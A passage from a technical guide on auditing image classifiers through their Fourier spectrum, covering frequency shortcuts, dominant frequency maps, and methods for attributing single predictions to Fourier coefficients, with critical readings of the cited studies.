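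| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-pass test images | Random tenth deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary images needed the high frequencies, since deleting them lowered its accuracy by 18 points. But the network trained on low-pass images did nearly as well without them, so the low frequencies contain almost everything the task requires. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn the surface statistics of their training images. Part of the 18-point drop probably occurred because the network had never seen a filtered image. Even deleting a random tenth of the coefficients, which doesn't target any band, doubled the error.

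Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy exceeded 30 percent on low-pass images reduced to blobs of color, and 50 percent on high-pass images in which people see almost nothing. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that networks could learn to recognize which large dataset a picture came from nearly as accurately from high-pass or low-pass versions alone as from the full images. These results show how much information each frequency band contains, but not which band an ordinary network uses, because the researchers trained a new network for each kind of filtered image.

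Yin and colleagues also introduced the **Fourier heat map**, which works by adding waves instead of removing them. Let $U_{u,v}$ be a single wave, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. The test image becomes

$$\tilde{x}=x\pm v_0\,U_{u,v},$$

with a random sign and a fixed strength $v_0$. The map shows the model's error rate at each position $(u,v)$ of the spectrum. An ordinary ImageNet network was highly sensitive to all but the slowest waves. Networks trained on noisy images resisted fast waves better and slow waves worse.

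As in Tsuzuku and Sato's experiment with single waves, a bright spot on the map shows that the model is sensitive to a frequency, not that it relies on it. The waves added to ImageNet images were also strong, with an amplitude of about 25 gray levels ($v_0=15.7$). In the idealized photograph described earlier, the image's own waves have amplitudes of about 9 gray levels at 2 cycles and 0.6 at 28 cycles. The added wave is therefore about 3 times as strong as the original at 2 cycles and 40 times as strong at 28, which may explain some of the extra sensitivity to fast waves.

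*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that a network trained on ordinary images uses high frequencies. The study split eight selected CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12. The network correctly classified the high-frequency parts, although people can barely see anything in them, and misclassified the low-frequency parts, which look almost identical to the originals. Because these examples were selected, they prove that such images exist but not that they are common. In the same study, networks trained only on low-frequency parts correctly classified 62 to 77 percent of ordinary test images, while those trained on high-frequency parts reached 20 percent at best.

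Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, measured how well an ordinary CIFAR-10 network could classify images from their high frequencies alone. It was right 43 percent of the time with only the frequencies beyond a radius of 10, and at chance (10 percent) with only those beyond 16. They then strengthened the high frequencies in the dataset and trained new networks. Accuracy on the frequencies beyond 16 rose to 30 percent when the added detail differed between classes, but stayed at chance when it was the same for all classes. Strengthening the high frequencies made the network use them only when they also helped predict the class.

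### The most distinctive band is learned first

A common summary of this research is that networks learn slow waves first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested whether that holds for classification when the most useful waves are fast. They divided the spectrum of 32 × 32 pixel images into four equal bands and built four synthetic datasets, each with a different special band. Every dataset had four classes:

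| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| Single-band | Only the special band |
| Three-band | The other three bands |
| Marked | The other three bands, plus a fixed pattern of eight diagonal waves |
| Four-band | All four bands |

They drew slow waves more often than fast ones to imitate photographs. They then trained a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and tracked its score for each class over the first 500 training steps. The network learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when the special band was the highest. AlexNet, VGG16 and a smaller ResNet also learned that class first.

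Lin and colleagues did find that training on CIFAR-10 moved from low to high frequencies over roughly the first 20 passes through the data. The two findings are compatible because low frequencies in photographs are strong and carry a lot of information about the class. The synthetic datasets show that an auditor can't assume a network will ignore a high-frequency pattern just because lower-frequency cues are available.

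Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues next deleted two of the four bands from the test images. In the datasets whose special band was the lowest or the highest, recognition of the four-band class changed by only 1 percentage point. They interpret this as a frequency shortcut because the network didn't need the whole spectrum to recognize a class that spans it. However, only the special band distinguishes the four-band class from the three-band class. The network didn't have to use every band to learn the labels, so its solution is efficient rather than wrong.

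### Ranking single frequencies with a dominant frequency map

Photographs have no labeled bands, so the researchers first looked for classes with an unusual spectrum. Let $E_c(u,v)$ be the average amplitude of the images in class $c$. Their measure, the accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum (ADCS), is

$$\mathrm{ADCS}_c(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\mathrm{sign}\big(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\big).$$

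With ten classes, the score at each frequency runs from −9, where every other class is stronger, to 9, where every other class is weaker. In ImageNet-10, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, zebra images had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird images were weaker than those of other classes across almost the entire spectrum. Networks learned both classes early. The measure requires no model and is quick to compute, but it ignores the size of a difference, so a class that is 1 percent stronger than the rest gets the same score as one that is twice as strong.

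To find out what a trained network uses, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues construct a **dominant frequency map** for each class:

1. They remove one frequency from all color channels of the images in the class.
2. They record how much the network's loss rises. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.
3. They repeat this for every frequency and keep the 5 percent with the largest rise. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 2,500 coefficients.
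4. They filter the test images of all classes with this mask and classify them again.

The last step gives a true positive rate, the share of the class's own images that the network still recognizes, and a false positive rate, the share of other images that it now assigns to the class. For zebras, a ResNet18's rates were 0.80 and 0.12. With 50 test images per class, it recognized 40 of 50 filtered zebras and called 53 of the 450 other images zebras, compared with only one when the images were unfiltered. For container ships, the rates were 0.54 and 0.19.

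Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues treat a high true positive rate together with a high false positive rate as the sign of a shortcut. The high true positive rate shows that the few remaining frequencies are enough for the model to recognize the class. The high false positive rate suggests that these frequencies lead to the same answer even when the picture shows something else.

The false positive rate is hard to interpret because a network has to put every image in some class, and it may have a default class for pictures that look like nothing in its training data. One of the networks in the study recognized 94 percent of container ships from 1 percent of the frequencies, but it also labeled 64 percent of all other filtered images as container ships. To check for a default class, an auditor can repeat the test with random masks that keep as many frequencies at each radius as the map does. If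 the network still labels most images as container ships, the particular frequencies in the map explain little of the result.

A low false positive rate does not rule out a shortcut either. The planted waves from the previous section appear in only one class, so a mask that keeps just those waves would leave the marked images recognizable to the model and the unmarked ones nearly blank. The true positive rate could be close to 1 and the false positive rate close to 0, even though the model relies only on the shortcut. The same might be true of Siamese cats in ImageNet-10, for which the ResNet18 had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.04. A more direct test is to copy the frequencies in the mask from images of the class into images of other classes and check whether the predictions change to that class.

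### Other training methods, another network and the horse test

The researchers repeated the analysis on networks trained with three kinds of data augmentation, which means training on edited copies of the images. AutoAugment applies an automatically chosen set of edits, AugMix blends several edited copies, and SIN replaces the texture of objects to emphasize their shape. Each cell gives the true and false positive rates with the top 5 percent of frequencies:

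| Training of the ResNet18 | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.80, 0.12 | 0.54, 0.19 | 0.80, 0.04 |
| AutoAugment | 0.26, 0.01 | 0.18, 0.06 | 0.22, 0.01 |
| AugMix | 0.16, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.24 | 0.34, 0.03 |
| SIN | 0.06, 0.00 | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.55 |

AugMix reduced the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships, and SIN created a strong one for Siamese cats. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that common augmentations make networks use more frequency shortcuts, so their better results on new data are partly an illusion. The table supports the weaker conclusion that augmentation changes which shortcuts a network has. Some of the improvements also depend on the cutoff. With the top 10 percent of frequencies, the AutoAugment network recognized 64 percent of zebras again.

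A shortcut can carry over to a network with a different design. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues used the maps of the ResNet18 trained with SIN to filter images for ViT-B, a Vision Transformer trained on the same ten classes. ViT-B had rates of 0.82 and 0.22 for Siamese cats and 0.92 and 0.25 for container ships. The Siamese cat map worked well on both networks, which fits the idea that the shortcut comes from the data. The container ship result doesn't show the same kind of transfer, because the ResNet18 that produced the map recognized only 6 percent of container ships with it, so it had no such shortcut. ViT-B may need less of the spectrum to recognize a ship.

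For the horse test, the researchers collected paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions of objects that resemble the ten original classes. They replaced zebras with horses, which have a similar shape but no stripes. The ResNet18 classified only 3 percent of the horses as zebras, while on average it matched the new classes to the original ones 37 percent of the time. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues conclude that the stripes had kept the network from learning the animal's shape.

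This is weak evidence for a harmful shortcut. Stripes are the most obvious difference between a zebra and a horse, so a good zebra detector should reject horses. The score also didn't follow the strength of the shortcut. The AutoAugment network had a much weaker zebra shortcut, but it called none of the horses zebras. A better test would use zebras whose stripes are hidden or blurred, since "zebra" would still be the right answer.

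### Searching for frequencies that work together

Removing one frequency at a time misses redundant cues, just as covering one patch at a time does. If a network can recognize a class from either of two frequencies, both score zero in the ranking.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search for joint subsets instead. Their **hierarchical frequency shortcut search** divides the spectrum into large blocks and draws many random subsets, each containing 60 percent of the blocks. For each subset, it filters a sample of training images, keeping only those frequencies, and measures the network's loss for every class. The subsets with the lowest loss for a class go on to the next stage, which draws 60 percent of what is left in smaller blocks. On the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, there are six stages:

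| Stage | Block size | Random subsets tried | Share of the spectrum kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 500 | 60% |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 500 | 36% |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 500 | 22% |
| 4 | 8 × 8 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 5 | 4 × 4 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 6 | 2 × 2 | 2,000 | 5% |

The best subset from the last stage becomes the class's dominant frequency map. The search took 198 hours for a ResNet18 on one graphics card. The researchers estimate that ranking single frequencies would have taken 8,500 hours, almost a year, because that method requires a separate round of deletions for every class.

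On ImageNet-10, the new search found strong shortcuts in six classes, where ranking single frequencies had found two. "Strong" here means a true positive rate of at least 0.6:

| Class | Hierarchical search | Ranking single frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Ox | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Airliner | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Frog | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Container ship | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Zebra | 0.70 | 0.80 |

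Some of this advantage is expected, because the test measures sufficiency and the hierarchical search selects frequencies for being sufficient. The older method selects frequencies that are necessary and then tests whether they are sufficient. The zebra row also shows that random sampling can miss a better subset.

The 2025 study no longer uses the false positive rate and counts a class as subject to a shortcut if its true positive rate is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, "window screen" was the only such class for the ResNet18 on the full ImageNet. The network recognized 66 percent of the original images in that class and 94 percent of the filtered ones. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio interpret a higher rate on filtered images as a sign that the network relies mostly on the dominant frequencies.

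Another possible explanation is that the filter may make almost any picture look like a window screen, because an image made from a few blocks of frequencies often contains regular ripples that resemble a screen's mesh. The false positive rate would show whether this is happening. If the network also calls filtered dogs and cars window screens, the 94 percent is due more to the filter than to how the network recognizes real window screens.

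### Where frequency shortcuts help and where they hurt

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared shortcut classes with other classes on several test sets, using two ResNets and two transformers. The networks were generally more accurate on the shortcut classes in ordinary ImageNet photographs, a newer set collected in the same way, and images with artificial noise, blur or weather. They were less accurate on those classes in cartoons, paintings and toys, and similarly accurate on both groups in sketches. The researchers attribute this to texture, which mostly survives in the corrupted photographs but is missing or very different in drawings.

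The shortcut classes also did better under an adversarial attack based on a single gradient. CCT, one of the transformers, had the most shortcuts of the four networks and resisted the attack best. It also scored 58 percent on the corrupted images, compared with 49 percent for a ResNet50, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

These comparisons don't show that the shortcuts caused the better results. The shortcut classes were already easier on unmodified images, so they may have done better under attack for the same reason. CCT and the ResNet50 also differ in design. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match human brain activity, along with control networks. Reliance on waves between 28 and 56 cycles per image had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness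 to attacks. But when they trained other networks to depend on that band, robustness didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

An auditor therefore needs to know where the model will be used before judging whether a frequency shortcut is harmful. A texture shortcut may work well when every image is a photograph of the real object and fail when users upload drawings.

### When the harmful shortcut is low-frequency

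Searches for hidden patterns often focus on fine detail. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a classifier should rely on fine detail, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, or recognizing AI-generated images. In these tasks, low frequencies mostly carry shading, background and camera effects.

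They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only real numbers, and grouped its coefficients into diagonals from slow to fast. In one experiment, they kept a trained network fixed and removed one diagonal at a time from the test images. Most of the accuracy depended on a few of the slowest diagonals. In another, they pruned the slow diagonals from both the training and test images and trained a new network. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10 percent. For fabrics, the best result came from pruning 17 diagonals, which contain only about 0.3 percent of the coefficients.

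The fixed-network experiment is the weaker evidence on its own. The slowest waves are by far the strongest, and the first diagonal is the average brightness of each color channel. Deleting it changes the image more than deleting a fast diagonal does, so a large drop in accuracy is expected. But the same procedure gave a much more even distribution on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the other datasets really are unusual.

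The retraining experiment gives stronger evidence because the training and test images match. The improvement shows that the original network had failed to use information available in its images, perhaps because the slow waves are easier to learn and draw the network away from the texture. Data preparation could also have contributed. The researchers normalized the pixel values separately for each pruned dataset, which amplifies the fine texture once the strongest waves are gone. This could make the texture easier to learn even without any shortcut.

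The largest gains came with artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies. Fog lowered the accuracy of the original networks by as much as 70 percent, and pruning improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40 percent. The main test pruned the images after adding the fog, which also removed much of the fog, so the improvement came partly from cleaner images and partly from networks that depended less on low frequencies. Results for blur were mixed because the new networks depended more on the fine detail that blur removes.

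A more natural test used photographs of the same kinds of objects in different settings, such as grass, rock and water, with no artificial corruption. The networks were trained on some settings and tested on another. Pruning raised accuracy by 8 percent in one case and 4 percent in another, but lowered it by about 1 percent on ordinary test images of galaxies and satellite scenes. The slow waves in those last two datasets are useful evidence, so relying heavily on them is not a fault in itself.

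Image size also affects the result. For types of ground, the contribution of the slowest diagonal rose from 28 percent at 224 × 224 pixels to 47 percent at 56 × 56. An auditor who shrinks images to save time may therefore overestimate how much a network depends on slow waves.

### Controls for a filtering result

A drop in accuracy after filtering can mean that the model lost its evidence or that the image looks strange to it. Other ways of disturbing a band cause different side effects, so they are useful as a second test:

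| Change | Advantage | What can mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Set the band to zero | Removes the pattern completely | Training images have no such gap in the spectrum |
| Scramble the phases | Keeps the strength of every wave | A model that measures only strength barely reacts |
| Add noise to the band | Leaves no gap in the spectrum | The model may be sensitive to noise in a band it doesn't need |
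| Retrain without the band | Training and test images match | The new model may use different evidence |

Shao and colleagues scrambled phases when they prepared training images. Scrambling breaks up edges and shapes in the chosen frequencies without leaving a gap in the spectrum. It would fail on the wave detector that adds the squares of its cosine and sine sums, because that total doesn't depend on phase. An auditor who tried only this method on a planted wave could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the wave.

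In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to images one octave (a doubling of frequency) at a time and measured how much it took to lower accuracy to 50 percent. The 14 people in the study were sensitive to noise in a range one octave wide, centered on the middle frequencies. For 76 networks, the range was between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise that people can ignore may disrupt a network. The researchers note that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results in people, so an auditor shouldn't expect the two tests to agree exactly in networks either.

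The auditor also has to find out whether the model's own software already filters the image. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that the image generator Imagen, used as a classifier, made mistakes more like people's than other models did, largely because it first shrank every picture to 64 × 64 pixels. A picture that size cannot contain waves above 32 cycles, so deleting a band at 84 cycles from the input of such a model would test nothing.

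Wolff and colleagues then blurred the test images for a large CLIP model, which matches pictures with text, without changing the model. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, where 0 means chance agreement about which images are hard and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine detail had therefore affected which pictures the model got wrong, even though it had learned from a very large collection of web images.

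A dominant frequency map is also not unique. When Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio ran their search five times on CIFAR-10, the filtered airplanes always had similar stripes, but in different directions and from different frequencies. Camera distance also changes a pattern's frequency. Stripes that repeat 28 times across a picture of a zebra repeat about 14 times if the camera is half as far away and the stripes fill the frame in both pictures. One mask for the whole class has to cover all these cases. An auditor can repeat the search and count how many coefficients the maps share. Two random maps of 2,500 coefficients would share about 125, so an overlap near that number gives little reason to treat any particular coefficient as important, even if the filtered images look alike.

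Finding no shortcut is weaker evidence than finding one. On CIFAR-10, a quick version of the search that tried 70 subsets instead of 15,000 found most of the classes with weak shortcuts but missed stronger ones. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio say their settings for the full ImageNet may also have missed some strong shortcuts. Testing the search first on a network with planted waves would show whether the chosen settings can find a known shortcut.

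Even a stable map describes a class rather than an individual image. A true positive rate of 0.80 for zebras means that the network failed to recognize 10 of 50 zebras after filtering. The remaining frequencies were enough for it to recognize the other 40, but it may have used different ones to classify the unfiltered photographs. To explain one disputed prediction, an auditor has to score the coefficients of that image.

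## Attribute a single prediction to Fourier coefficients

An auditor can score the Fourier coefficients of a single image using the same gradient that produces an ordinary pixel heatmap. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020) gives the general method. If $T$ is an invertible transform and $z=T(x)$ are the coefficients of image $x$, the model's score $S(x)$ can be written as a function of the coefficients, $S(T^{-1}(z))$. Most attribution methods work on this function without any change to the model.

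### Gradient times input for each coefficient

Let $x_n$ be the pixels, $g_n=\partial S/\partial x_n$ the gradient, and $X_k$ and $G_k$ their Fourier transforms. The single index $k$ stands for the pair $(u,v)$, and $\theta_{kn}$ is the angle of wave $k$ at pixel $n$. Gradient times input gives pixel $n$ the score $g_n x_n$. Replacing $x_n$ with the inverse transform turns the sum over pixels into a sum over waves:

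$$\sum_n g_n x_n=\frac1N\sum_k X_k\sum_n g_n(\cos\theta_{kn}+j\sin\theta_{kn})=\frac1N\sum_k \overline{G_k}\,X_k .$$

The bar marks the complex conjugate, which has the opposite imaginary part. The two terms of a conjugate pair have opposite imaginary parts, so these cancel in the sum. Each coefficient therefore receives

$$R_k=\frac1N\,\mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{G_k}\,X_k\big),$$

and the scores add up exactly to the pixel total. The coefficients $k$ and $-k$ always get equal scores. Because nobody can remove one without the other and still have a real image, it makes sense to report the pair's score, $2R_k$.

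In the eight-pixel row, the fast-wave detector has $G_4=8$ and the row has $X_4=16$. Coefficient 4 therefore scores 8 × 16 / 8 = 16, and every other coefficient scores zero. The pixel scores add up to the same total, but they are 112, −105.1, 102 and so on.

The calculation takes one backward pass and two fast Fourier transforms. Comparing the sum of the scores with the pixel total will catch most programming errors. A common error is forgetting to double the score of each pair when the software returns only half of the spectrum for real images, where each pair appears once. The gradient and the image must also refer to the same array. Most networks receive pixels that have had an average color subtracted and then been divided by a standard deviation. The division cancels out in $R_k$, but the subtraction changes $X_0$, so the score of the zero frequency depends on the preprocessing. For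 a color image, the auditor adds the scores of the three channels.

### Amplitude and phase

If $\varphi_k$ is the phase of $X_k$ and $\gamma_k$ the phase of $G_k$, the score becomes

$$R_k=\frac1N\,|G_k|\,|X_k|\cos(\varphi_k-\gamma_k).$$

A wave scores high only if it is present in the image, the model is sensitive to it, and its crests line up with the gradient's. Strengthening a pair of waves by 1 percent changes $S$ by about 1 percent of $2R_k$, so the score describes the effect of amplitude. The imaginary part, which cancelled in the sum, describes the effect of phase. Shifting the pair's phase by a small angle $t$ (in radians) changes $S$ by about $-\tfrac{2t}{N}\mathrm{Im}(\overline{G_k}X_k)$.

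Ignoring the phase can completely hide a model's dependence on a frequency. Suppose a detector multiplies the eight-pixel row by a one-cycle sine and adds up the products. The row's slow wave is a cosine, so the output and every $R_k$ are zero. But $G_1=-4j$ and $X_1=40$, so their product has an imaginary part of magnitude 160. Shifting the row two pixels to the right raises the output from 0 to 40. An auditor can also map $|G_k||X_k|/N$ to find every frequency the model responds to. This measure covers both amplitude and phase, but its values no longer add up to the pixel total.

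If shifting an image sideways, with pixels wrapping around the edge, doesn't change a model's output, it doesn't change $R_k$ either, because the phases of $X_k$ and $G_k$ change by the same amount. Real networks are only approximately invariant to such shifts. Shifting the image by a few pixels and recomputing the map is a quick way to see which peaks are stable.

### Integrated Gradients along a Fourier path

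Because the Fourier transform is linear, the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows through the pixels is also a straight line in the coefficients. If $A_k$ is the transform of the gradient averaged along the path, and $X'_k$ are the baseline's coefficients, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_k=\frac1N\,\mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{A_k}\,(X_k-X'_k)\big).$$

These scores sum to $S(x)-S(x')$. An auditor who has already computed Integrated Gradients for pixels can reuse the averaged gradient without further passes through the network.

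*Time series saliency maps* (2025) derives Integrated Gradients for any invertible, differentiable transform, including those with complex coefficients. It notes that this allows baselines that would be hard to define otherwise, such as the same signal with certain components filtered out. For an image, the baseline could be the same photograph without the waves between 25 and 31 cycles. Coefficients outside that band then get an attribution of zero, and the attributions inside it add up to the exact change in score caused by removing the band. This splits the result of a filtering test among individual waves, but the auditor has to suspect the right band first.

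If you don't suspect a particular frequency band, a uniform image of the photograph's average color is a better baseline than black. The path from that baseline to the photograph then raises the contrast from zero to full, and the zero frequency gets no attribution because the average color never changes.

### Transforming a finished heatmap answers another question

It is tempting to take a finished pixel heatmap and compute its Fourier transform. The result describes how quickly the scores vary from pixel to pixel, which is different from the contribution of each wave in the image. Multiplying the gradient by the image mixes their frequencies: a gradient wave with 4 cycles and an image wave with 1 cycle produce heatmap waves with 3 and 5 cycles. For the eight-pixel row and the fast-wave detector, the two calculations give:

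| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each coefficient, $R_k$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transform of the finished heatmap | 16 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 800 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The 800 at index 4 comes from the row's average brightness and would still be there if the row contained no fast wave. The entries at 3 and 5 belong to waves that the row doesn't contain and the detector doesn't use. The correct value, 16, is at index 0 instead, because that entry in the transform of any heatmap is the heatmap's total.

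Transforming the signed gradient alone, as in earlier sections, is legitimate. The mistake is to transform the product.

### Relevance propagation through an added Fourier layer

Vielhaben and colleagues call their version of the recipe a virtual inspection layer. They insert two linear layers before the network, one that transforms the signal into Fourier coefficients and one that transforms the coefficients back into the signal. The network receives the same input as before, but LRP can now propagate the scores one layer further, from the time points to the coefficients.

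LRP gives time point $n$ a relevance equal to its value times some factor $c_n$. The relevance of a coefficient is then $\mathrm{Re}(\overline{C_k}X_k)/N$, where $C_k$ is the transform of the factors. This is the gradient times input formula with $c_n$ in place of the gradient, and the total relevance again stays the same. Checking the total is worthwhile here because the closed formula printed in the paper omits a scaling factor and subtracts the phase where the paper's definitions require adding it. Computing $c_n$ requires dividing by the signal, so values near zero need a small constant in the denominator. This matters for images because normalization puts ordinary mid-tones near zero.

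LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input placed equal shares of attribution on the right frequencies for the artificial sums of sine waves, as expected for a network that was only slightly nonlinear. The methods differed on the spoken-digit network. In a deletion test on frequencies, the area under the curve was 0.28 for LRP, 0.32 for Integrated Gradients, 0.38 for gradient times input and 0.59 for the plain gradient, where lower is better. The plain gradient is the only one of the four that does not account for the strength of each wave. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from the test, since removing a strong wave changes the signal more.

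### Removing frequencies in combination

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues ranked frequencies for a class by removing them one at a time. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this for single images, measuring how much each removal lowered the class score. They preferred removal to gradients because they found its results more consistent. On CIFAR-10, low frequencies received a larger share of the attribution in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks than in an ordinary network.

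Shapley values also account for frequencies that work together or duplicate each other. Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat every frequency component except the average brightness as a player. They estimate each component's value for the true class by starting with an image that contains only its average brightness and adding the components in randomly sampled orders.

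A full-size image has about 25,000 conjugate pairs, so a single order with separate pairs would take about 25,000 runs of the model. Grouping the pairs makes this practical. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) computed frequency-based Shapley values with only 25 groups for images of 224 × 224 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 was sensitive to higher frequencies than an attack-resistant one, and this sensitivity led it to classify an altered picture of a primate as an insect. However, grouping hides a decisive wave because its effect is averaged with those of the other waves in its group.

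Chen and colleagues found large differences between individual images. In an image of a goldfish, low frequencies supported the right class and higher ones mostly counted against it. The support for a shark came mainly from the high frequencies that form its outline. On CIFAR-10, components with large positive and large negative values occurred at every frequency. A band's average can therefore be near zero even when it contains strong effects, because they cancel out. An auditor should report both the signed sum and the sum of absolute scores for each band.

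*FreqRISE* removes a random half of the frequencies, runs the model, and repeats this 3,000 times for the artificial signals and 10,000 times for speech. It needs neither gradients nor a fixed order. A frequency's score is the model's average output over the runs that kept it. An irrelevant frequency therefore scores the overall average instead of zero, which makes the raw maps hard to read. The paper sets scores below a chosen cutoff to zero. Subtracting the average output of the runs that removed the frequency would be a simpler correction.

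The random masks did well on planted signals. On the same kind of artificial data that Vielhaben and colleagues used, the study counted how many of the top-ranked frequencies were the right ones:

| Method | Network trained with little noise | Network trained with heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| *FreqRISE* | 100% | 100% |
| LRP | 99.1% | 63.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.1% | 52.4% |

Both networks classified every test signal correctly, so accuracy did not reveal that the gradient-based rankings had become unreliable for one of them. On real speech, *FreqRISE*'s advantage nearly disappeared. In the deletion test on spoken digits, the areas were 0.119 for *FreqRISE*, 0.128 for LRP and 0.150 for Integrated Gradients.

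The method would not reliably detect small effects of single coefficients in a large image. If the model's output varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the effect of one pair of coefficients, estimated from 3,000 masks, has a standard error of about 0.011. Among 25,000 irrelevant pairs, the largest estimated effect would be about 0.045 by chance. A pair that truly changes the output by 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from these, so masks for images should cover groups of neighboring frequencies.

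XACT, a newer method from *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, uses gradient descent to search for a mask that keeps a small, smooth set of coefficients and preserves the prediction. In the test with dialing tones and decoys, 97 percent of the coefficients it ranked in the top two were correct, compared with 93 percent for *FreqRISE* and 84 percent for LRP. On recordings of speech and sleep, no method was best on every measure.

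### A frequency method that still returns a pixel map

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, split each image's spectrum into a low and a high band and perturb each separately. The method collects gradients using the perturbed images and multiplies them by small pixel changes, so despite its name, it scores pixels rather than frequencies. Like any other pixel heatmap, it therefore can't show that a classifier relies on a wave that fills the image.

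The method has a setting $\alpha$ that runs from 0 (only the high band) to 1 (only the low band). The values that gave the pixel maps the best insertion scores were 0.1 for the transformer MaxViT-T, 0.4 for Inception-v3, 0.7 for ResNet-50, and 0.8 for both VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. These values do not measure how much each model relies on low frequencies, because they were chosen by insertion score and $\alpha$ also changes the strength of the image's own bands. Yavari and colleagues suggest only that the setting may indicate which band is useful for a model.

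### Fast Fourier Correlation

Liu and colleagues designed Fast Fourier Correlation (FFC) for scoring single coefficients at low cost. It works as follows:

1. Keep the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the image $x$.
2. Subtract this gradient, multiplied by a step size $\mathit{lr}$, from the image. Repeat for $E$ steps. The result is an image $x'$ that the network should classify with a lower loss.
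3. Take the Fourier transforms $X_k$ and $X'_k$ of both images.
4. Give each coefficient the score

$$A_k=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(X_k\overline{X'_k}\big)}{|X_k|}-|X_k| .$$

The published settings are $\mathit{lr}=1000$ and $E=5$. The score is based on the idea that changing the image to suit the network preserves or strengthens the waves the network relies on and alters the rest.

The formula is easier to judge after a single step. Let $G_k$ now be the transform of the loss gradient, so that $X'_k=X_k-\mathit{lr}\,G_k$. Inserting this gives

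$$A_k=|X_k|-2\,\mathit{lr}\,\frac{\mathrm{Re}\big(X_k\overline{G_k}\big)}{|X_k|}=|X_k|+2\,\mathit{lr}\,s_k ,$$

where $s_k=-\mathrm{Re}(X_k\overline{G_k})/|X_k|$ is proportional to how fast the loss falls as wave $k$ gets stronger. With more steps, the sum of the gradients replaces $G_k$. The single-step formula is a good guide, since Liu and colleagues found that one step and 50 steps gave deletion scores within 4 percent of each other.

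FFC thus adds a wave's amplitude to the model's sensitivity to that amplitude, whereas gradient times input multiplies them. With a tiny step, FFC ranks waves by amplitude and ignores the model. With a huge step, it ranks them by sensitivity and ignores how much of each wave the image contains. Three invented waves show the difference:

| Wave | $\lvert X_k\rvert$ | $s_k$ | FFC, $\mathit{lr}=1$ | FFC, $\mathit{lr}=1000$ | Product $\lvert X_k\rvert s_k$ |
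|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, but the model ignores it | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Fairly strong, and the model uses it | 200 | 0.05 | 200.1 | 300 | 10 |
| Almost absent, but the model is sensitive to it | 2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 802 | 0.8 |

At the published step size, the wave that contributes most is ranked last. Other numbers would give other rankings, but no single step size makes a sum behave like a product.

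The balance also shifts from image to image. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability that the model gives to the wrong classes. If that probability is 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the gradient is about a hundred times smaller, and the same step size moves the ranking toward pure amplitude. The published algorithm does not normalize the gradient. Software that averages the loss over a batch of 128 images also divides each image's gradient by 128, so the batch size alone can reorder the coefficients. An auditor who uses FFC should compute the loss for each image separately and report the size of both terms.

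An earlier method by members of the same group, described in *Fourier Feature Attribution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has a related weakness. It takes the Fourier transform of the finished gradient-times-input map and subtracts $|X_k|$ from the transform's magnitude. When the gradient is small, that magnitude is close to zero, so the formula as printed gives the highest scores to the weakest waves.

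### How much of the evidence amplitude explains

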